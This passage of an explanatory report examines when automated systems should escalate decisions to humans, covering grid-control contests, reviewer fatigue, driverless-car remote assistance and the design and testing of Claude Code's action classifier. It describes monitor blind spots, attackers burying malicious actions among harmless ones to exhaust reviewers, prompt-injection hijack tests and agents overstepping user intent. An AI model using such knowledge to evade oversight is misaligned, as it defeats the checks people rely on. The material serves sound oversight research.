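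This makes the last alarm worth more than the first. If attacks arrive at random about once a day, there is a roughly even chance of another within 16 hours. A program that uses its last alarm on a doubtful case may be unable to warn anyone about that attack, so its threshold for raising an alarm should rise as its alarms run out.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, because a later one would leave the operator no time to study the problem and an earlier one would be too vague. An alarm at the ideal time, 35 minutes ahead, scored 100 points if it named the right region and 67 if it didn't. The points fell towards either end of the window. The published formula reduces them linearly, but the published scores fit a squared version, under which an alarm 40 minutes ahead keeps 96% of its value instead of 80%. A failure without a useful alarm scored −200,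 and a week without failure scored 100. Alarms counted for 30% of the total score and the cost of running the grid for the rest.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Score for running the grid | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Score for alarms | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a useful alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
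| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner gave more useful warnings with fewer alarms. It searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted mainly to overloads as they appeared, including some it could have fixed.

Both programs still raised an alarm for most of the failures they did not usefully warn about, but usually too late. In six of these seven cases, the best alarm came only 10 minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes before. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine useful alarms identified the right region. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither program was trustworthy enough yet.

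They also attached the same simple alarm rule to two other programs. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 runs for a program that never acted, but in only 10 for a program that fixed problems. When the rule also simulated the loss of further lines, the figures rose to 21 and 13. An overload nearly always led to failure if the program did nothing. The program that fixed problems often cleared the overload, but by then the unnecessary alarm had used up budget. A map from the signal to the harm from an error therefore needs refitting whenever the controller improves, even if the signal and the grid stay the same.

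The competition used a formula in place of a human operator. An alarm earned points but brought no help, so the results show how well programs rationed their warnings, but not whether a person would have prevented the blackouts. The organisers chose the 1.5 alarms a day and the 35-minute ideal.

### Later work on the grid

In the 2023 edition, programs had to warn before a line failed that they might not cope with losing it. The documentation of Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competition, gives the default points for each attack on a line:

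| | No alert beforehand | Alert beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the next hour | 1 | −1 |
| Blackout within the hour | −10 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that the attack would cause a blackout, these points give an alert a higher expected score than no alert when 2*q* − (1 − *q*) > −10*q* + (1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 1/7 (about 14%). But an alert before a quiet hour loses no points, so this scoring does little to limit how often a real operator would be interrupted.

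Alert scores decided a close contest. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the software company that came top on the final test scenarios, reports an overall score of 65.0 for the company's program and 64.1 for its nearest rival. Their alert scores were 61.1 and 49.0. However, the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Artelys second.

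Another approach is to train a separate model to predict when the controller will fail. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, using about 40,000 simulated failures of three controllers. Their best model distinguished survival from imminent failure 87% of the time. When it also had to predict whether the failure was 5, 15 or 25 minutes away, it was right 82% of the time. A five-minute warning would have been too late to count in the 2021 competition.

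Half of the moments in the data came before a failure, far more than in normal operation. Suppose a tenth of the day's 288 steps are heavily loaded but safe, and the model is wrong about 13% of them. The model would then raise nearly four false alarms a day, more than twice what the 2021 budget allowed.

European researchers are now preparing tests with people. AI4REALNET, an EU project that runs until March 2027, is building failure prediction and uncertainty estimates into the alarm functions of an open-source assistant for control rooms (Bessa, 2026, in *AINETUS*). The project has also defined 62 performance measures and protocols for assessing operators' workload and trust (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*). Such tests could replace the assumed 1.5 alarms a day with a measured figure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes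 GridOptions, a grid tool that only advises and leaves the operator in full control.

### A threshold that depends on load

An attention budget limits the number of requests but assumes that the operator handles each one equally well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer whose catch rate falls with use. The reviewer is perfect for the first *K* reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20%:

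*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*)),

where *n* is the number of reviews so far. The simulation gives each of 125 actions by coding agents a risk score and escalates those at or above a threshold. A dangerous action can get through because it scores too low or because the tired reviewer approves it. The table shows the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions get through.

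| Capacity, *K* | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in each case, because harmless actions use up the care that the dangerous ones need.

We can apply the same curve to the pump from earlier sections, where a check costs $5 and a mistake costs $500. If the engineer's capacity is 25 reviews, their catch rate is 100% after 25 reviews, 60% after 45 and 20% after 65. As the catch rate falls, the cost rule's threshold rises from a 1% chance of error to 1.7% and then 5%.

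Even those thresholds are too low while the engineer is still tiring, because each review makes the engineer less likely to catch errors in later ones. Suppose the engineer has done 30 reviews and will do 20 more today, each of a change with an expected error cost of $50. One extra review now lowers the catch rate for all 20 by two percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 20 × 0.02 × $50 = $20. This raises the full cost of asking from $5 to $25.

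An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious policy escalated 88% of the harmless actions, and after 50 harmless actions the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time. A higher threshold, which escalated 26% of the harmless actions, kept the reviewer fully alert until the attacker had sent about 100 of them. This defence only works if the malicious action still scores above the higher threshold.

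The fatigue curve is assumed, not fitted to real reviewers, and the finding that escalating everything is worse follows largely from its shape. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, as a real one could by taking a break. All 125 actions come from one domain, coding, so the 64% is not a target for other systems.

Raising the threshold also leaves more risk unreviewed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. A company can usually tolerate delays in its software agents, but grid controllers and moving cars can't wait in the same way.

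### What people catch as prompts accumulate

The best direct evidence of declining attention comes from coding. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited to work with Anthropic's coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

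The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks commands automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published counts make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

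These figures suggest that a good trigger can lose most of its value when a person makes the final decision. If the classifier had escalated the 937 commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had answered in the same way, they would have stopped only 137 dangerous commands. The testers might have been more careful, though, if they had been warned that the classifier had flagged the command.

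The testers also added little as a backup to the classifier. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they blocked 6, or about 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if they had caught these at the same rate as the rest. A designer who applies reviewers' average catch rate to the errors that an automatic check misses will probably overestimate how many of those errors reviewers will catch.

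The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue or habit, but people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, so part of it may be because they make up more of the group that reached 50. Even the early rate is far below the perfect initial performance that *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes.

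### From the test to real work

The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, and a swapped command may stand out more than one that arises naturally from the task. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing the classifier as the new default.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't measure how many dangerous ones users miss. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

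People may not pay attention even when their own files are at risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents working on users' files, and found that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often the approval step catches harmful actions.

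Attention also depends on what people are asked to approve. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each of the four groups of 20 used a different display.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
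|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The best display raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76%, but it isn't clear that organising the facts worked better than showing the plain log. After adjustment, organising the facts did better by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better.

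Reviewers also took about 17 seconds longer with the best display than with the short description. The extra time is worthwhile if the expected harm from an error outweighs about 55 seconds of the reviewer's time, ignoring the few extra harmless requests that reviewers refused. The volunteers had no other work and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had more reason to look closely than a programmer approving the fiftieth command of the day.

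Trained operators have more expertise, and reviewing may be their main job. They may also work long shifts in which real errors are rare, so the 13.6% could be too low or too high for them. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes measuring each cyber operator's load and routing reviews accordingly, instead of assuming that operators never tire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. The catch rate measured with planted errors can then replace one borrowed from another workplace in the cost rule.

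### When every car asks at once

Fatigue builds up over hours, but a single event can overwhelm reviewers in minutes. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may still ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

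According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during a power outage, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

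In a hypothetical example, 40 staff who each spend 30 seconds on a request can clear 80 requests a minute. If 120 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes for a response. If arrivals then fall to 60 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour.

To keep pace, the company would need 60 staff, or a way to answer each request in 20 seconds. It could also answer urgent requests first, which would protect the ambulance route but not shorten the queue. If 12 of the 120 requests each minute are urgent, those cars get an answer almost at once, and the wait for the others rises from 15 minutes to nearly 18.

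The remaining option is to ask less often. Suppose a remote worker's time costs $1 per request, a stopped car costs $2 a minute, including the delay to traffic behind it, and the worker catches 80% of errors. A 30-second wait then costs $1, so a car should ask when the expected error cost exceeds ($1 + $1)/0.8, or $2.50. The crossing at the start of the report has an expected error cost of $5.40, so the car should ask. With a 15-minute wait, the threshold rises to about $39, and the car should cross without asking. If the car can't tell whether someone is in the road and the expected error cost is $1,000, it should still wait.

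Even this leaves out the effect on other cars. Each request takes up three-quarters of a second of the team's capacity, so removing one from the front of a queue of 1,200 saves the other cars a combined 15 minutes of waiting.

Among other changes after the outage, Waymo gave its cars more information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had designed the confirmation requests for an earlier, smaller deployment. Fewer requests should shorten queues, but the cars will then make more decisions alone in unusual traffic, when estimates based on ordinary days are least reliable.

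A staff shortage may not have been the only cause of the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause delays well beyond those due to understaffing. Some Waymo cars were blocking others, so answering a car in the middle of a line would not have freed it. Waymo would have had to treat the line as one problem and start with the car at the front. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

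### A wrong answer to a good question

A fast answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally. No crash occurred.

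The car had stopped correctly, and staying put would have been the right fallback. The worker turned a correct decision into a wrong one, and the catch rate doesn't include this kind of error.

A wrong "yes" at the bus would have held up traffic until the bus left, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for an answer that releases a car than for one that keeps it waiting. For example, the company could ask a second worker to confirm every "no". If each worker is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 2,500 cases. But two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake.

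The car could instead overrule the worker when its own cameras detect flashing lights. That would have helped in Austin, but a car that rejects human advice can also get stuck. Smith said this might explain the San Francisco jams, before Waymo published its account of the backlog.

Remote workers may not be the main cause of the school bus incidents. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars could pass stopped school buses after slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the software fix in November 2025, and that US regulators have opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the Austin incident.

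### How long a human needs

A correct answer helps only if it arrives in time. *Takeover time* is the time a person needs, after the system asks, to notice the request, understand the situation and take control or give an answer. The controller should ask only if

time left > wait in the queue + takeover time + time to carry out the decision.

Suppose a car on a motorway travels at 30 metres per second and detects a closed lane 450 metres ahead, which leaves 15 seconds. The driver needs 6 seconds on average to look up and take over, and changing lanes takes another 5. The average driver finishes with 4 seconds to spare. But if one driver in twenty needs more than 12 seconds to take over, those drivers won't finish in time. To allow for a 12-second takeover, the car has to alert the driver at least 510 metres before the closure. If it detects the closure later than that, it needs to be able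 to slow down or stop by itself.

Takeover time varies with what the driver is doing. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a prototype that predicts how a driver will respond to a takeover request and uses lights, sounds or vibrations when attention is too low. A trigger could use the same prediction to ask a distracted driver to take over earlier.

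Earlier requests rely on less certain predictions, so asking every driver at the first hint of a closure would produce more false alarms, which drivers might learn to ignore. The grid competition's 10-to-60-minute window was meant to balance the risks of asking too early and too late. When a cyclist is three seconds away, no human has time to respond, so the car has to brake by itself.

### What to do while waiting

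People often assume that stopping is the safest fallback, but the right choice depends on the system.

| System | Possible fallback | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Water pump | Keep the present speed | A tank that is still filling may overflow |
| Power grid | Take the best corrective action available | The action may move the overload to another line |
| Driverless car | Pull over and park | There may be no free space, especially in a traffic jam |
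| Software agent | Pause before the next command | A half-finished update may leave a service offline |

A power grid cannot be paused while a human decides what to do, the way a car can be parked. In the 2021 competition, a line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could overload other lines and start a chain of failures. The ideal warning came 35 minutes before failure, so the program had to keep acting after raising the alarm, or it could lose the line before the operator responded.

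Whether the car should wait in its lane or pull over depends on how long the answer will take. Suppose again that waiting in a traffic lane costs $2 a minute. Pulling over costs $6 in lost time and manoeuvring, and then 20 cents a minute. Staying put is cheaper for waits up to 3 minutes 20 seconds, and pulling over is cheaper after that. A 15-minute wait costs $30 in the lane and $9 if the car pulls over at the start. The car therefore needs an estimate of the queue when it asks, because after ten minutes of waiting, traffic may prevent it from pulling over.

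Using the $9 fallback instead of the $30 one also lowers the threshold for asking during the outage, from about $39 to $12.50. A car with a good place to wait can therefore ask about more decisions than one that would block the road.

The fallback also affects how much autonomy a company can claim for its cars. The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation, and at Level 4 a car must be able to handle a failure and stop safely without a human driver. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3. He has pushed for the standard to define a minimum acceptable stopped state.

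Finally, the designer has to decide what the system does if no answer comes. A software agent that asks to delete files can treat silence as a refusal, since the deletion can usually wait. A self-driving car can't stay at a junction indefinitely, so after a set time it might creep forward, turn off the main road or call a recovery crew. The designer should test what happens when the whole fleet makes the same move at once, because an event that leaves one car without an answer may leave hundreds of others without one.

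## Testing a trigger before and after deployment

A trigger can score well in a test and still be expensive to use, because each measure of performance leaves something out. Suppose the waterworks tries two triggers on the same 10,000 speed changes. The pump controller would get 100 of them wrong: 90 small mistakes that cost $100 each and 10 serious ones that cost $20,000 each. Each check costs $5, and we assume for simplicity that the engineer catches every mistake the trigger escalates.

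| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes escalated | 300 | 600 |
| Small mistakes missed | 10 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Serious mistakes missed | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Miss rate | 18% | 51% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Total cost | $162,500 | $28,000 |
| Regret | $162,000 | $27,500 |

The *miss rate* is the share of mistakes that the trigger lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct changes that it escalates. Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Trigger A does better on all three measures but costs almost six times as much, because it misses eight of the ten serious mistakes. Accuracy is especially misleading when mistakes are rare. A trigger that never escalated anything would be 99% accurate, even though its misses would cost $209,000.

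A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms for each mistake caught. Trigger B's rate of 5.6% means 551 unnecessary checks, or 11 for each mistake caught. If mistakes were ten times rarer, the same rate would mean more than 100 unnecessary checks for each one caught.

Total cost accounts for severity, but a single rare event can dominate it, as the flood did in the pump's low band. One more serious miss would have raised Trigger B's cost from $28,000 to about $48,000.

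Regret is the total cost minus the cost of making the best choice for every change. Here, the best choice is to check only the 100 mistakes, which costs $500. On the same data, regret ranks triggers in the same order as total cost. It is more useful for comparing sites, where a low total cost may simply mean that the decisions were easy. But no real trigger could reach zero regret, and designers can rarely calculate regret outside a simulation.

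All of these figures describe a single threshold. To compare triggers across thresholds, a designer can plot the error rate among the decisions the controller makes alone against the share of decisions it makes alone. With a good signal, the error rate falls quickly as the controller hands over more cases. The curve still weights all errors equally, regardless of how serious they are.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

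*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this curve can matter. Its READY method looks for the least human review that lets an AI agent meet a reliability target. The study tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the study assumed that answers below a confidence threshold went to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison below as a way to measure the burden of oversight.

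| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Error rate on the more confident half of cases | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Cases sent to review to meet a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with that review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

A hospital that chose the more accurate agent would pick GPT-5.4 and need a third more human review than with Sonnet 5. The two agents make about the same number of mistakes, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its mistakes from its correct answers. Reliability is the share of decisions automated times the agent's accuracy on them, plus the share reviewed times the reviewer's accuracy. For Sonnet 5, that is 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 85.6%.

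Both agents end up well above 76% because READY requires more than an average above the target. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target, then tested it unchanged on the other half. An agent passed only if its lower 95% confidence bound was above 76%. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds passed, compared with 46% without the five-point margin. The agent GLM-5.2 failed because its lower bound was 72.5%, even though its estimated reliability was 76.2% and it needed review on only 10.9% of cases.

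A comparison at one target can be misleading, though. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better, yet Qwen needed 61.9% of its answers reviewed and MiniMax only 33.9%. Many of an agent's answers have the same confidence score, so the threshold can move only in jumps, and Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target. The comparison also assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but they may be right less often on the hardest cases, which are the ones a good trigger sends them.

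### From stored cases to live decisions

Testing can proceed in five stages: held-out data, simulation with injected faults, running in shadow, limited release and random audits.

The designer should split the data into training and held-out test sets by whole episode, so that all steps of an episode fall in the same set. Consecutive steps are often nearly identical, so if step 14 is in the training data and step 15 in the test data, the trigger can score well by recognising the episode. Chatrath and colleagues also keep repeated runs of one task together, and recommend doing the same for natural groups such as cases from one patient or customer. A designer who adjusts the threshold after seeing the held-out results needs a fresh set of cases to test the new threshold.

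Even with a clean split, the score may not measure the right thing. Wang and colleagues cite a study of failure prediction in which the ranking score was based on pairs of runs, almost all of them from different tasks. Early in a run, the predictors were close to chance at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, so they had mostly learned which tasks were hard.

The labels need checking too. In one public set of 58 failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues found that 25 ended with an answer that no agent had written. A content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer. In 21 of those 25 runs, the labels attributed the failure to another agent, usually the web browser agent.

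Simulation exposes a trigger to faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. These should include faults that produce no error message, because a trigger tested only on explicit errors would look much better than it is. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues review, agents flagged 91% of tool faults that produced an explicit error, but only 59% of those that returned a plausible wrong value.

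The simulation also needs harmless cases that closely resemble the dangerous ones. For *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 coding tasks in which a project's own tool damages a file, and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. One approval model blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins, so its blocks did not distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. A test using only the dangerous tasks would have made the model appear to provide some protection.

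In *shadow running*, the trigger scores live decisions and records which ones it would have escalated, but it can't stop any of them. The existing safeguards stay in place. The waterworks would learn how many requests the engineer should expect, whether they arrive in bursts, and whether the signal is always available in time. It would also see the outcomes of any changes that go ahead unreviewed, which avoids the problem of selective labels.

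Shadow running can't show how an intervention would change the rest of a run. Chatrath and colleagues point out that saved runs are enough to compare thresholds when review happens after the agent has finished, because the review can't change the run. If a human can step in partway, the designer has to run each version of the trigger for real or in simulation. The household agents in ReDAct made fewer calls for help than expected from their calibration runs because getting help changed what happened next.

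A limited release gives the trigger real authority over a small part of the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class toward another, and keeping a permanent minimum of required approvals. For example, a month of safe speed adjustments is not evidence that the pump controller can open valves safely. The waterworks should also decide in advance what would end the trial, because it is easy to find reasons to discount an incident after it happens.

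### Auditing what nobody escalated

Once the trigger is in use, reviewing the escalated decisions cannot reveal a miss, because a miss is a mistake that the trigger did not escalate. In the waterworks' original records, the controller would have escalated 1,000 changes, including 38 mistakes, and acted alone on 9,000, including 9 mistakes. If those 9,000 had included 900 mistakes, the records of escalated changes would be the same.

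The waterworks therefore has to investigate a random sample of unescalated changes. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI decisions, checked its own ratings this way. About 23% of the rated decisions met a criterion for referral to a senior reviewer. Senior reviewers also checked a random sample of the rest, and their review moved 2% of that sample across the study's threshold for validity or harm. If that rate holds for all the unreferred decisions, the referral criteria missed wrong ratings on about 1.5% of all rated decisions.

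Audits take up reviewers' time that could go to escalations. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated this tradeoff for payment fraud, where it may take weeks to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent. The system automated a type of decision only when enough random audits supported it. On one dataset it automated 84.4% of decisions, but reviewers still had to examine 24.1%, made up of the 15.6% left to humans and another 8.5% that were automated but audited. Automation started late when there were too few audits, and too many audits took up the time it was supposed to save.

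### The rule of three

Suppose a trigger faces *n* dangerous cases in a test and misses none. If its true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

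*m* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore requires the trigger to catch about 30,000 dangerous cases in a row. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the test needs about 47,000 cases.

Harmless cases don't count towards *n*. The waterworks' original records had 47 mistakes in 10,000 changes, so collecting 30,000 mistakes would take more than six million changes. Injected faults are quicker to collect, but the bound then applies only to faults like the injected ones. Some safety-critical systems need failure rates far lower than 1 in 10,000, which are impractical to prove by testing alone.

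The same equation gives the number of audits needed to find a failure. A few audits are enough if failures are common, but not if they are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited work would fail. If only 1% would fail, it takes 459 audits to have the same chance.

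### Claude Code's action classifier

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. This trigger is unusually well documented, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its original design. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project do too, because the user can undo them with version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

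The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, in which the agent might argue for a bad action, or tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans the tool results. The classifier did worse when Anthropic added the explanations and tool results. When Anthropic removed the user's messages instead, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

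A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second stage could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

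When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Control returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is present, the program stops. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, so reaching either limit usually means that the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier labels dangerous. However, the system doesn't refer a harmful action to the user if the classifier allows it.

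The miss rate depends heavily on the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as cancelling "old" jobs when some belonged to other people.

| Test of the early version | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, 91 unsafe actions that the classifier checked | 70% |
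| Ambiguous tasks, all 142 unsafe actions | 81% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The gap between the last two rows matters for any trigger. In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent caused the harm by editing a project file, which the design exempts from checking. A test of the classifier alone would not have counted them.

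Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to spend two weeks *red-teaming* it, which means attacking a system to find weaknesses and improve it. Apollo inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and shared some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

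Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, since Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the shared ones. If the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version would miss 6% plus 2% of the other 88%, or just under 8%.

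Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. Its announcement gives no new false-alarm rate, so some of the gain could come from blocking more actions of every kind. The earlier comparison, in which the classifier far outperformed 1,053 human testers, didn't measure false alarms either, because it counted only dangerous commands.

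A test by another company, Trajectory Labs, shows why independence matters in the rule of three. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile content succeeded in auto mode, which suggests an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario always turn out the same way, there are only 72 independent cases, and the bound is about 4%. The test is also weak evidence about the classifier, because even without the classifier, an average of only 0.09% of attacks on the newest models succeeded, which is less than one in 720.

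Wu and colleagues found that auto mode's classifier lacked information it needed, which a stricter threshold can't fix. In their tests, a command looked the same whether the tool it started was harmful or not. Of their 102 dangerous tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. Their alternative runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, reports what changed, and then decides whether to keep the result. When this replaced the built-in classifier, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm. They ran auto mode's classifier on a different model from Anthropic's, and the tasks suit their method, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work.

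### How a validated map decays

A mapping from a signal to the harm an error would cause can become inaccurate when conditions change, even if the trigger stays the same.

The environment may change. For example, if the waterworks connects a new district, the same signal value may go with more mistakes or more serious ones. Comparing this month's signal values with those in the calibration data is an easy way to get a warning, but it can't show whether the risk at a given signal value has changed. Deng proves that, without some assumption about how fast risk can change, the same signals and past audits are consistent with every current automated decision being right and with every one being wrong.

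The detection method is therefore to keep auditing at random and discount old results. Deng adds an allowance for age to the upper bound on the error rate. Suppose the waterworks accepts at most 1% errors, assumes the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, and has audits that are four months old on average. It then has to show from the audits that the rate was below 0.6%, which takes 500 clean audits instead of 300. Before looking at the results, the waterworks has to judge how fast the error rate could rise.

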